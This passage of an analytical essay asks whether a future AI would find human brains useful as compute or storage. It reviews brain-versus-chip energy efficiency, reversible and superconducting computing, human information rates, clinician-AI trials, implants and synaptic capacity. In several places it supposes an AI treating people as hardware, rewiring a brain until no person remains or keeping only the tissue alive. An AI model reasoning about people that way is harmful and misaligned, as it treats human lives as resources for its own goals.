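Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier that represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane. If N particles cross on average, the count typically fluctuates at random by about √N, so the signal has roughly √N distinguishable levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so it needs about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell puts the number at about 100,000. By DaemonicSigil's reading of Cannell's essay, each multiplication takes about 6,000 eV.

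A digital circuit needs far fewer particles than an analogue one, because it can represent an 8-bit number with eight switches. DaemonicSigil calculates that the minimum energy for digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers is less than 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Cannell objects that a real digital multiplier contains many switches and the wires between them, so in conventional hardware it would use as much energy as an analogue one and take up far more space.

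The table shows how much depends on this disagreement. The figures for the brain and the chips come from the previous section, converted from operations per joule to joules per operation.

| | Joules per multiply-and-add |
| --- | --- |
| Erasing 16 bits at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Cannell's minimum for 8-bit analogue multiplication | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Human brain, per synaptic signal | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
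| Nvidia Rubin R200, 4-bit, peak | about 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Nvidia B300, 4-bit, attention only, sustained | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

Cannell's minimum is about 20,000 times the thermodynamic one. In the comments on Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that a single signal involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions that the cell has to pump back, and that each step wastes energy. Cannell replied that the molecules and ions provide the precision. Yudkowsky thought this didn't explain why the task needs so many of them. The digital alternative suggests that it doesn't. The brain needs large numbers of them because it represents quantities by amounts of molecules and ions.

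Even on Cannell's terms, 8 bits may be too many. Measured synapses have about 26 levels (4.7 bits), which by the same rule takes about 700 particles, roughly a hundredth of the number needed for 8 bits. Cannell anticipated this objection and argued that learning needs about 8 bits, and that a minority of very precise synapses use most of the energy.

#### Wires

Wiring takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell models a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses 0.1 to 1 eV to copy a bit to the next. This comes to 10 to 100 femtojoules to move a bit one millimetre, close to what wires in real chips use. For all the brain's axons and dendrites together, the estimate is 0.1 to 1 watt.

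DaemonicSigil replies that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, because moving it doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had conceded this for light and for superconductors, which carry current without resistance, but thought both impractical inside a chip.

The physicist Steven Byrnes rejected the model for ordinary metal wires too, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). When a transistor slowly raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the whole wire rises together. No part of it ever holds a different bit from the rest, so no bit is copied from segment to segment and the Landauer limit doesn't apply.

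Byrnes also argues that chips lose so much energy because their wires run at a far higher voltage than the signals need. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the electrical noise, but ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, and chip makers use the same voltage for the wires. That is about 700 times the necessary voltage, and so about 500,000 times the necessary energy. Byrnes describes several ways to avoid this mismatch, such as tiny voltage converters at every transistor or minute mechanical switches. He considers them physically sound, and laboratories have demonstrated some of them, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips any time soon.

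A reader named spxtr compared Cannell's figure with a commercially available coaxial cable. According to the calculation in Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), 100 metres of the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second and lose about 0.9 watts as heat. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a lower bound. The cable is too thick to fit into a chip, but the example shows that Cannell's bound is not a physical limit.

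### What kind of limit it is

Cannell's estimates add up to a minimum of about 0.2 to 2 watts for a machine that does what the brain does at the brain's size. The brain uses 20 watts, so such a machine could be at most 10 to 100 times more efficient. This is a little more than the essay's conclusion suggests, partly because Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts.

Cannell estimates that a computer as powerful as the brain could be 10 to 100 times smaller. Its shorter wires would use less energy, so Cannell puts the brain "a few" orders of magnitude from the limit for a machine of any size. Cannell argues that heat stops brains from shrinking, since a brain a tenth as wide that gave off the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But the formula behind that figure is for objects that cool by radiating heat. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that brains and chips cool by contact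 with a fluid, which in a machine could be liquid nitrogen. Cannell doubted that coolant could remove heat fast enough as the surface shrank, and they left the question unresolved.

In the same comments, Cannell said that the essay covered only conventional computers, the irreversible kind that people know how to build, and that "obviously" a reversible computer could eventually be more efficient than a brain. Another commenter objected that Cannell often left out this restriction when calling the brain close to thermodynamic limits, and Cannell accepted the criticism. The restriction matters because a thermodynamic limit would apply to anything a future engineer or AI could build, whereas a limit on conventional computers would not apply to other kinds.

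Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing Cannell's bound on a cable. The prizes were for technical arguments he considered new and substantial, but he claimed no expertise, so they don't settle whether Cannell's bound is right. He had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, but the contest left him much more sceptical, and he judged the model of wires as rows of segments "likely invalid". He still found much of the essay's discussion of trade-offs between speed, memory and energy sensible.

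Cannell also cites an estimate that the best possible conventional GPU would be only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. Nvidia's peak efficiency with 8-bit numbers has already risen about threefold from the H100 of 2022 to the Rubin R200 of 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the estimate concerns individual switches and some of Nvidia's gain probably comes from arranging them better. Nvidia's gain is still a reason not to assume that a limit on the efficiency of switches equally limits the whole machine.

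### Chips that work more like brains

Cannell expects the next large gains to come from neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout by keeping memory and processing together. Cannell estimates that moving the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from a graphics card's memory to its processor just once would take almost 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. (Batching would share that cost among many users.)

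Computing in memory is one way to keep memory and processing together. It uses a grid of wires in which inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and a component at each crossing stores one connection strength as its electrical conductance. The current through each crossing is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and each column adds up its currents. The grid therefore performs thousands of multiplications and additions at once without fetching any of the stored numbers. Some neuromorphic chips save energy by updating only the artificial neurons that are active. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives this as a reason to expect them to need less energy than a graphics card for the same task.

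Precision is the main obstacle for analogue grids. The most efficient designs that Cannell cites come close to the essay's estimate of the brain's efficiency, but only with numbers of fewer than 4 bits. Analogue components also can't shrink as far as digital switches, because each needs room for enough charge to outweigh the noise. Low precision matters less now that Nvidia designs its mainstream AI chips to calculate with 4-bit numbers. But if Cannell's accounting is right, analogue chips would be about as efficient as the brain, rather than far more efficient.

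A more speculative design, proposed by researchers at the company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a "thermodynamic computer" that would use the noise directly. Many AI models choose at random among likely answers, and an ordinary chip uses energy to suppress natural random fluctuations and then to generate artificial ones. According to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026), the new design could do certain AI computations with up to 10,000 times less energy. That figure comes from simulations, and a commercial chip seems to be years away.

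### Superconductors and the cost of cooling

Superconducting circuits eliminate resistance in the wires, the loss that Cannell considered unavoidable in conventional chips. They work only when very cold, and until recently they lacked a good memory. Infobae's *El MIT desarrolla un dispositivo superconductor que promete acelerar a las computadoras* (November 2026) describes a device from MIT that addresses the memory problem. It has an extremely thin superconducting film between two magnetic layers. The film carries current freely when the layers' magnetic fields point in opposite directions and resists it when they point the same way, so the device can store a 0 or a 1. It keeps its data without power, and the researchers rewrote one device without disturbing its neighbour, as a useful memory requires.

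Another group has come close to the Landauer limit. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a single vortex, a tiny magnetic whirlpool inside a superconductor. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* reports that in one configuration the work per cycle was as low as four times the limit. The researchers estimate that such a memory could run at about five times the limit. They measured a vortex as an oscillating force moved it back and forth, and used simulations to study the energy needed to manipulate information, so they haven't yet shown that they can erase a bit using so little energy.

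The experiment ran at 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C, where the Landauer limit is some 70 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat out, and Carnot's limit on heat engines applies to refrigerators in reverse:

minimum work per joule of heat removed = (room temperature − cold temperature) ÷ cold temperature.

To move one joule of heat from a circuit at 4.2 kelvin to a room at 293 kelvin, a perfect refrigerator needs (293 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2, or about 69 joules of work. Each joule lost in the circuit therefore uses about 70 joules in total. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the energy used for cooling cancels the whole benefit of the lower Landauer limit, so erasing a bit at five times the cold limit takes as much energy as erasing one at five times the room-temperature limit.

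Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a claimed million-fold efficiency advantage over today's chips but points out that refrigeration reduces it. A perfect refrigerator would reduce it to about 14,000 times. Real refrigerators at this temperature need several times more energy than a perfect one, and if one used 500 joules per joule of heat removed, the advantage would be about 2,000 times. These figures are for a single memory bit and leave out the wires, logic and control circuits of a working computer.

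Cooling to less extreme temperatures takes much less energy. DaemonicSigil notes that some superconductors work in liquid nitrogen, at about 77 kelvin, where a perfect refrigerator needs less than 3 joules for each joule of heat it removes. A computer in deep space could also give off heat to surroundings that are already cold. A brain can't use either method because it has to stay at 37 °C.

### Computers that recover their energy

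Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing anything. An ordinary adder turns 2 and 2 into 4 and discards the inputs, so nobody can tell from the 4 whether they were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Landauer considered keeping a record of every step but thought the records would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution that Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, saves a copy of the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes each record instead of erasing it. This doubles the running time, but in 1989 Bennett showed how to save much of the extra time by using a little more memory.

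The physicists Carlsmith interviewed disagreed about whether this works. Wolpert thought that reusing the computer requires erasing everything it has stored, including the old input, which would eliminate the savings. Riedel replied to this kind of objection that inputs and outputs are usually tiny compared with the intermediate results. Riedel's answer seems stronger, at least for AI. A language model with 32 billion parameters performs roughly 32 billion multiply-and-adds to produce one token, which takes fewer than 20 bits to write down. Running the calculation backwards clears nearly all the intermediate results.

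A reversible computer also has to avoid the heat that comes from changing voltages abruptly. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares an ordinary chip's power supply to a hammer and a reversible chip's to a pendulum, whose energy swings back and forth so that the next operation can reuse part of it. Vaire Computing has built a test chip called Ice River that works this way, with the oscillating power supply on the chip itself. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder circuit, which is consistent with the 30% saving because 1 ÷ 1.41 is about 71%. The chip ran at 500 million cycles a second.

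Ice River is modest evidence for DaemonicSigil's claim that a machine can recover the energy in its bits, but it is far from competing with Nvidia's chips. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the company had deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple and that the second would aim for competitive performance. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as proofs of concept. Cannell had dismissed reversible computing as more or less one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Frank now works at Vaire. According to the company's website, its staff believe that all computation will be reversible in 15 years, though Vaire has an obvious interest in saying so.

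The main difficulty is that a reversible computer gives off more heat the faster it runs. Earley worked out the exact relationship in 2022. As Earley told FirstPrinciples, running a chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so two slow chips do the work of one fast chip on half the electricity. A hundred chips at a hundredth of the speed would use a hundredth of the electricity. This suits AI because its computations split easily into parts that run side by side.

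At present prices, though, reversible computing isn't worth the money. By Yang and Armour's figures for accelerators and electricity, buying a second set of chips to halve the electricity bill would save at most $850 a year and take nearly 30 years to pay for itself. Reversible computing would make economic sense only if chips became much cheaper or energy much scarcer.

Cannell raises another problem with reversible chips in the comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's prize announcement. An ordinary chip restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small errors before they build up. A reversible chip doesn't do this automatically, so it would have to use energy to erase its errors from time to time. Cannell also expects large reversible machines to be bulky and sensitive to heat, but nobody has yet built one large enough to test this.

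### What follows for the first step

If the critics are right, the brain uses at least 10,000 times the energy that physics requires, and its lead of 3 to 30 times over current chips in raw operations is small compared with the room for improvement. These figures don't show when better machines will arrive. The best reversible chip so far saves 30%, and superconducting memory is still at the stage of single bits. But an AI deciding whether to keep billions of people as hardware would be planning decades ahead, and could itself work on the engineering.

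If Cannell is right, conventional machines will never be more than perhaps 10 to 100 times as efficient as the brain. That limit doesn't support the claim that an AI would need people, because an AI has no reason to prefer brains once machines are equally efficient. Cannell expects machines to reach that point, and predicts that better software and neuromorphic chips will eventually run a brain-sized AI on about 10 watts. The power supply of the near future could then run a trillion such AIs.

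Computers might not need to match the brain's efficiency. Byrnes said in the discussion of the prize that a computer could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less to run than a worker on the minimum wage. Such a computer would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that all the world's power, which he put at less than 5 trillion watts, would run only 250 million of these machines. So the brain's efficiency could matter to an AI that had used up the cheap energy and wanted more minds than it could power, though such an AI would also have the strongest motive to build better hardware.

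Brains could keep an advantage permanently only if no machine could ever match their efficiency, and neither Cannell nor the critics suggest that. A brain is made of ordinary matter, so its existence proves that matter can compute at least that efficiently.

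## Whether an AI could run its own computations on a human brain

Step 2 of the argument is that an AI could use the brain's capacity for its own purposes. A brain's synapses carry an estimated 70 to 700 trillion signals a second, but those signals already run one person's senses, movements, thoughts and breathing. Little of the tissue seems spare. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that even a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind someone in part of their field of view, which suggests that there is no duplicate circuit to take over.

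A computer chip can do different jobs because it has an instruction set, a short list of basic commands such as "add these two numbers". A program is a sequence of those commands in memory, and loading a different program gives the chip a different job. A brain has no instruction set. Its computations depend on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, and those connections developed over years to serve one body. A brain also keeps its memory and processing in the same place, so it has no separate memory into which anyone could load another program.

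If an AI were to use a living brain anyway, it could ask the person to do a task, connect to the brain through implants, or rewire the brain so thoroughly that the person no longer existed.

### Asking the person

An AI could ask a person to do a calculation without any new technology, since language already works as a slow kind of programming. But asking gives access to very little of the brain's raw capacity. Suppose someone takes five seconds to multiply two small numbers and add the result to a running total. In that time, their brain uses 100 joules and its synapses carry at least 350 trillion signals. With the same energy, Nvidia's B300 chip would do about 110 trillion multiply-and-add operations at the sustained rate given earlier.

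Zheng and Meister, who are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. Their method is to work out how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time. If all the outcomes are equally likely,

bits per second = log₂(number of possible outcomes) ÷ seconds.

Predictable actions carry less information. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist strikes the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

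Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 65 bits of information, and one record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits a second. The table gives some of their other figures, with an internet connection for comparison.

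| Activity | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Typical American home internet connection | 262,000,000 |

The last figure comes from Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*. At 10 bits a second each, all eight billion people together would produce 80 billion bits a second, which a single 100-gigabit data-centre network link could carry.

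The estimate of 10 bits a second depends on how much information a word contains. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured how well language models could predict the speech in English audiobooks. The better a model predicts the next word, the less information the word adds. The estimated rate was 28 bits a second with a small model and 25 with a much larger one. The readers averaged about 163 words a minute, almost exactly the speed at which Zheng and Meister estimate that a listener takes in 13 bits a second. The estimates differ because a word contains roughly nine bits by Kamper's measurement and five by theirs. At Kamper's figure, the typist would produce nearly 20 bits a second.

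A more basic objection is that the estimate ignores most of what the nervous system does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit may hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that even a crude description of posture (14 groups of joints, 10 positions each, 10 times a second) takes about 465 bits a second. That is an overestimate, because joints don't move independently and each posture is easy to predict from the last. Still, the objection seems right, and it would matter to an AI that wanted humans for skilled manual work. For an AI that wanted them for calculation, the relevant rate is the slower one for deliberate thought.

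People's answers can be valuable even at a low bit rate. Communicating a choice among 32 possible chess moves takes only five bits, however much thought went into it. Asking people therefore makes most sense for problems that are short to state, hard to solve and short to answer. Olin-Ammentorp notes that a person can't handle independent requests in parallel, as a chip does with a batch. Meister told Scientific American that why people can't do this is "a deep mystery".

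### Whether people improve an AI's answers

Answers from a human brain are worth having only if the AI could not have done as well without them. According to *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a human and an AI playing chess together do better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone.

More detailed evidence comes from medical diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access gained little from its greater accuracy.

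Later trials found better ways to combine the two, but the model alone still did at least as well. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the model each made a diagnosis, and the model then compared the diagnoses and commented on the differences. Clinicians averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 85% with the model if it gave its opinion first, and 82% if it gave its opinion second. The model alone scored 90%. The trial therefore gives no sign that the clinicians improved the model's results, though the model's lead over the teams wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they worsened them either.

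People can't easily tell when a model is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, the physicians accepted good advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) but rejected bad advice less often (35% of the time instead of 92%).

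This problem gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model is right in a fraction a of cases, and a person checks its work. The person corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones. They improve the result only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s.

If the model is right 90% of the time, the person improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. At 99%, they have to be more than 99 times as likely.

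The best evidence for adding people comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which used a weighted vote to combine five language models' answers with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already made on 2,133 written cases. Nobody was asked to check the models' answers. The mixed groups beat individual physicians, individual models, and groups made up only of physicians or only of models, because people and models made different mistakes. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis at all, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases.

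Those models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and each missed the right diagnosis in at least 34% of the cases. Newer models leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (KIOS, April 2026) reported on a study in which a reasoning model from OpenAI, using only the written records, outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases. Combining the votes of physicians and models could still help if the newer models still make different mistakes from people, but nobody has shown that an AI would need physicians for this rather than a second, differently trained model.

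TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes an article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and others, who predict that by 2030 AI alone will outperform doctors using AI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies behind the prediction are simulations and that not all of them support it.

The results across other fields are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately (g = −0.35). AI agents did most of the searching and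 reading for this analysis, with only small human checks, but the same researchers' conventional 2024 analysis had found the same pattern in mostly older kinds of AI (g = −0.23).

An average like this hides the cases that an AI would care about. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 analysis by who was better at the task. Where people were better, the team did better than either people or the AI alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided a job between them. A sensible AI would therefore consult people only on the parts of a job that people did better, and their usefulness would depend on how many such parts remain.

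In late 2026, people still do some things better than AI. Xie and Alanwar tested robot-control models on scenes whose layout had always revealed the task during training. When they changed the instruction but kept the layout, one model never carried out the new instruction, and another did so in only 28% of trials. Most people would find this easy. Vision models often answer questions about a picture without using the picture. People also need 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer words to learn a language than a large language model does. In medicine, the emergency study tested the AI on text alone, whereas a doctor also has to watch and listen to the patient. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, argues that patients will still value what physicians offer besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. These are all reasons to employ people as workers, but none involves running the AI's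 own computations on their brains.

### Reading and stimulating a living brain

An implant could connect an AI to the brain without going through the person's hands or voice. Elon Musk has said this is the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at only about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work as well.

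The implants they describe are slower than that. A typical research device records from about 100 electrodes, or one for every 860 million neurons in the brain. In 2021 researchers used an implant to decode a paralysed person's attempts at handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. In 2023 some of the same researchers decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second calculated the same way. Neuralink described a system with thousands of channels in 2019, but Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that extra electrodes don't proportionally increase what people can express. More electrodes record the same intentions more clearly, but the person still has to form each intention, then choose and confirm what to say.

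An AI that treated the brain as hardware could record from neurons directly, without needing the person to confirm anything, so an implant could collect more than the 10 bits a second that a person's behaviour conveys. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex also transmits about 10 bits a second. A million electrodes recording one neuron each could therefore collect around 10 million bits a second.

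But those recordings would reflect the person's own mental activity. Jiang lists the kinds of things a better implant could pick up, such as a word someone is preparing to say, a movement they might still cancel, tiredness, or what they are paying attention to. A speech implant works because the person's brain has already done the hard part, turning a thought into instructions for the mouth, and a computer then recognises the result. Recording the output of that computation doesn't let anyone replace it with another. Much of the remaining data would be a processed version of what the person is looking at, which an AI could get from a camera.

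Putting information in has proved harder. Early retinal implants stimulated the cells at the back of the eye with signals from a video camera, but Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that all the patients had remained legally blind. Stimulation does help control epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and artificial touch signals have improved people's control of a robotic arm. In these cases, the stimulation adjusts or informs something the brain already does.

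Jiang explains why nobody could upload a skill such as playing the piano. The pattern of activity in one pianist's brain fits that pianist's hands, muscles, senses and past mistakes, so copying it into someone else's brain would not make them a pianist. Jiang limits this argument to bodily skills and leaves open whether an implant could write in facts or abstract ideas. A calculation unrelated to the body would avoid the mismatch between bodies, but it would still have to fit wiring that differs between brains.

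### Slow parts, many at once

A brain would be slow even if an AI could program it freely. A neuron's pulses last a millisecond, so it can signal at most about a thousand times a second, and most neurons fire far less often. Chips switch about a billion times a second, and even Vaire's reversible chip ran at half that rate.

The difference in speed matters most when each step needs the result of the one before. A billion such steps take one second at a billion steps a second, and more than 11 days at a thousand steps a second. Using more brains wouldn't help, because the steps can't be done at the same time.

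Brains make up for their slow parts by using many of them at once. A person can recognise an object in half a second, which leaves time for at most about 500 signals in a row. This is possible because the visual cortex has some 10,000 modules, each with about 100,000 neurons, that work on different parts of the scene at the same time. Modern AI models also consist mostly of operations that can run in parallel, so a brain's slowness doesn't rule it out for running them, and a chip's million-fold advantage in switching speed overstates how much sooner it would finish. But AI chips are built for the same parallel work, and programmers have copied the visual cortex's method of applying one small circuit across a whole image. The part of the brain that would be most useful as a parallel processor therefore does a job that machines can already do.

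### Programming the tissue itself

But all this describes human engineers, and a far more capable AI might learn to program living tissue. Nothing in physics forbids it. Cortex is also more adaptable than the stroke example suggests. Xie and Alanwar cite findings that in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision processes sentences instead, and that blind volunteers learned to see with a camera when a device pressed its image onto the skin of their backs. Researchers have also trained cultured neurons to do simple tasks.

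In those people, however, the brain reorganised itself by its own rules and in ways that benefited them. An AI would have to solve several more problems to install a program of its choice.

- It would need a map of the brain's 10¹⁴ or more synapses and their strengths, made without killing the tissue. It would need a new map for each person.
- It would have to translate its program into changes to those synapses. No general method exists for doing this, and the method would have to cope with the randomness of synapses and the extra computing in dendrites.
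- It would have to make the changes. At a million synapses a second, resetting 10¹⁴ of them would take more than three years.
- It would have to stop the brain from undoing the work. Synapses change with use, so the program would drift unless the AI kept correcting it or found a way to switch off learning without switching off anything else.
- It would need a fast way to move data in and out. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second into the brain, but the body has no comparable route out, so the results would have to leave through implants.

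Solving all of these problems would bring the AI only a modest gain in computing power. The brain's advantage in raw operations over the chips of 2026 is a factor of 3 to 30, and the AI would get the full advantage only if its program used the synapses as fully as the brain's own activity does. Tools that could read and set trillions of connections inside a living head would probably also let the AI build artificial hardware on the same principles, which it could access without working through a skull.

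A partial rewiring might leave the person in place. Some defenders of the processor version of *The Matrix* suppose that a brain stays healthy only while it is running a person, which would explain why the machines maintain a simulation. If so, the AI would have to share the brain with the person and use only the leftover capacity. If not, a fully rewired brain would no longer contain a person, and the AI would have a reason to keep only the tissue alive.

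## What the brain and DNA can store

An AI might still want to use people for storage, which seems easier than running programs on them because stored data only has to stay where it is. A storage medium's quality depends on its capacity, its density (how much data fits into a gram), how fast data can be written and read, and how reliably it keeps data over time. Humans look promising because of the brain's capacity and DNA's density, but their speed and reliability also need checking.

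### How many bits a synapse holds

Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores most of its long-term memory in the strengths of its synapses. A synapse with n possible levels of strength holds log₂(n) bits, so one that could only be strong or weak would hold one bit. Estimating a synapse's capacity therefore requires counting its levels.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to test how precisely the brain sets the strength of synapses. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on a dendrite, and a larger spine means a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same signals, so if the brain sets strengths precisely, their spines should be the same size.

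1. The researchers reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, from electron microscope images. They found ten usable pairs and added seven from two other rats.
2. The spines in each pair were almost the same size. The typical spread within a pair was 8.3% of the average volume.
3. Across all the spines, the largest had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
4. They then worked out how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the last, which gives ln 60 ÷ ln 1.17, or about 26 sizes. That is 4.7 bits.

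Raising the threshold from 69% to 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold matters little. The small sample, 17 pairs from one region of the rat brain, is a bigger weakness.

The capacity of a whole human brain is then

bytes = synapses × bits per synapse ÷ 8.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the human brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses can store 59 to 590 terabytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* rounds this up to 1,000 terabytes.

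Later studies found fewer bits per synapse. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the spines from the same block of tissue by size and found 24 classes that don't overlap. A synapse would hold 4.59 bits if every class were equally common, but they aren't, which reduces the figure to 4.1. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and found only 2 to 3 bits in a spine's volume or surface area. At that rate the brain would hold 25 to 375 terabytes. Most of the range still comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses.

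Reading a synapse this precisely would be slow, because its response to any single signal is partly random. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse responding to one signal in ten needs about 1,300 signals to average out the randomness. At one signal a second, that takes about 22 minutes.

### What a lifetime of input adds up to

Zheng and Meister call an estimate of 50 terabytes, made in the same way, a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every possible combination of synaptic strengths would produce a working brain. They prefer to ask how much information gets in. Using their figure of 10 bits a second for human perception and behaviour, 80 years of continuous input comes to

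10 bits × 86,400 seconds × 365 days × 80 years ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits,

or about 3 gigabytes. That assumes the person never sleeps and never forgets anything. Filling 59 terabytes at the same rate would take about 1.5 million years.

Even expert memorisers are slow. Zheng and Meister cite a record of 1,467 binary digits memorised in five minutes, which is 183 bytes, or about two lines of text in a book.

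The senses take in far more than 10 bits a second, but people forget most of what they see within moments. Cannell, whose essay on brain efficiency came up earlier, estimated that a person receives about a million bits a second even after compression. Over a billion seconds (32 years), that adds up to 10¹⁵ bits, close to Cannell's estimate of what the synapses can hold. Cannell thought the match was probably not a coincidence, but the calculation works only if the brain keeps nearly everything that reaches the senses.

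Some of that input could still shape the brain without the person being aware of it. Zheng and Meister consider a classic experiment in which the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly rewired itself to match. If the cortex learned perfectly that lines fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, it would have learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. One experiment can't rule out larger amounts of unconscious learning, and bodily skills may well take more data than the 10-bit rate allows. But to store a file this way, an AI would need a way to convert it into such a skill and back.

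### What people can give back

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. (The limit on erasing bits is named after a different Landauer, Rolf.) One of his methods used memory experiments, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle describes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988). People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would count. People who had never seen the material often took the same test, to show how many questions could be answered by luck or intelligent guessing. The researchers converted the difference between the groups' results into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

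One estimate is that people remember about two bits a second, whether the material is visual, verbal or musical. Over a lifetime, that comes to a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thought the estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

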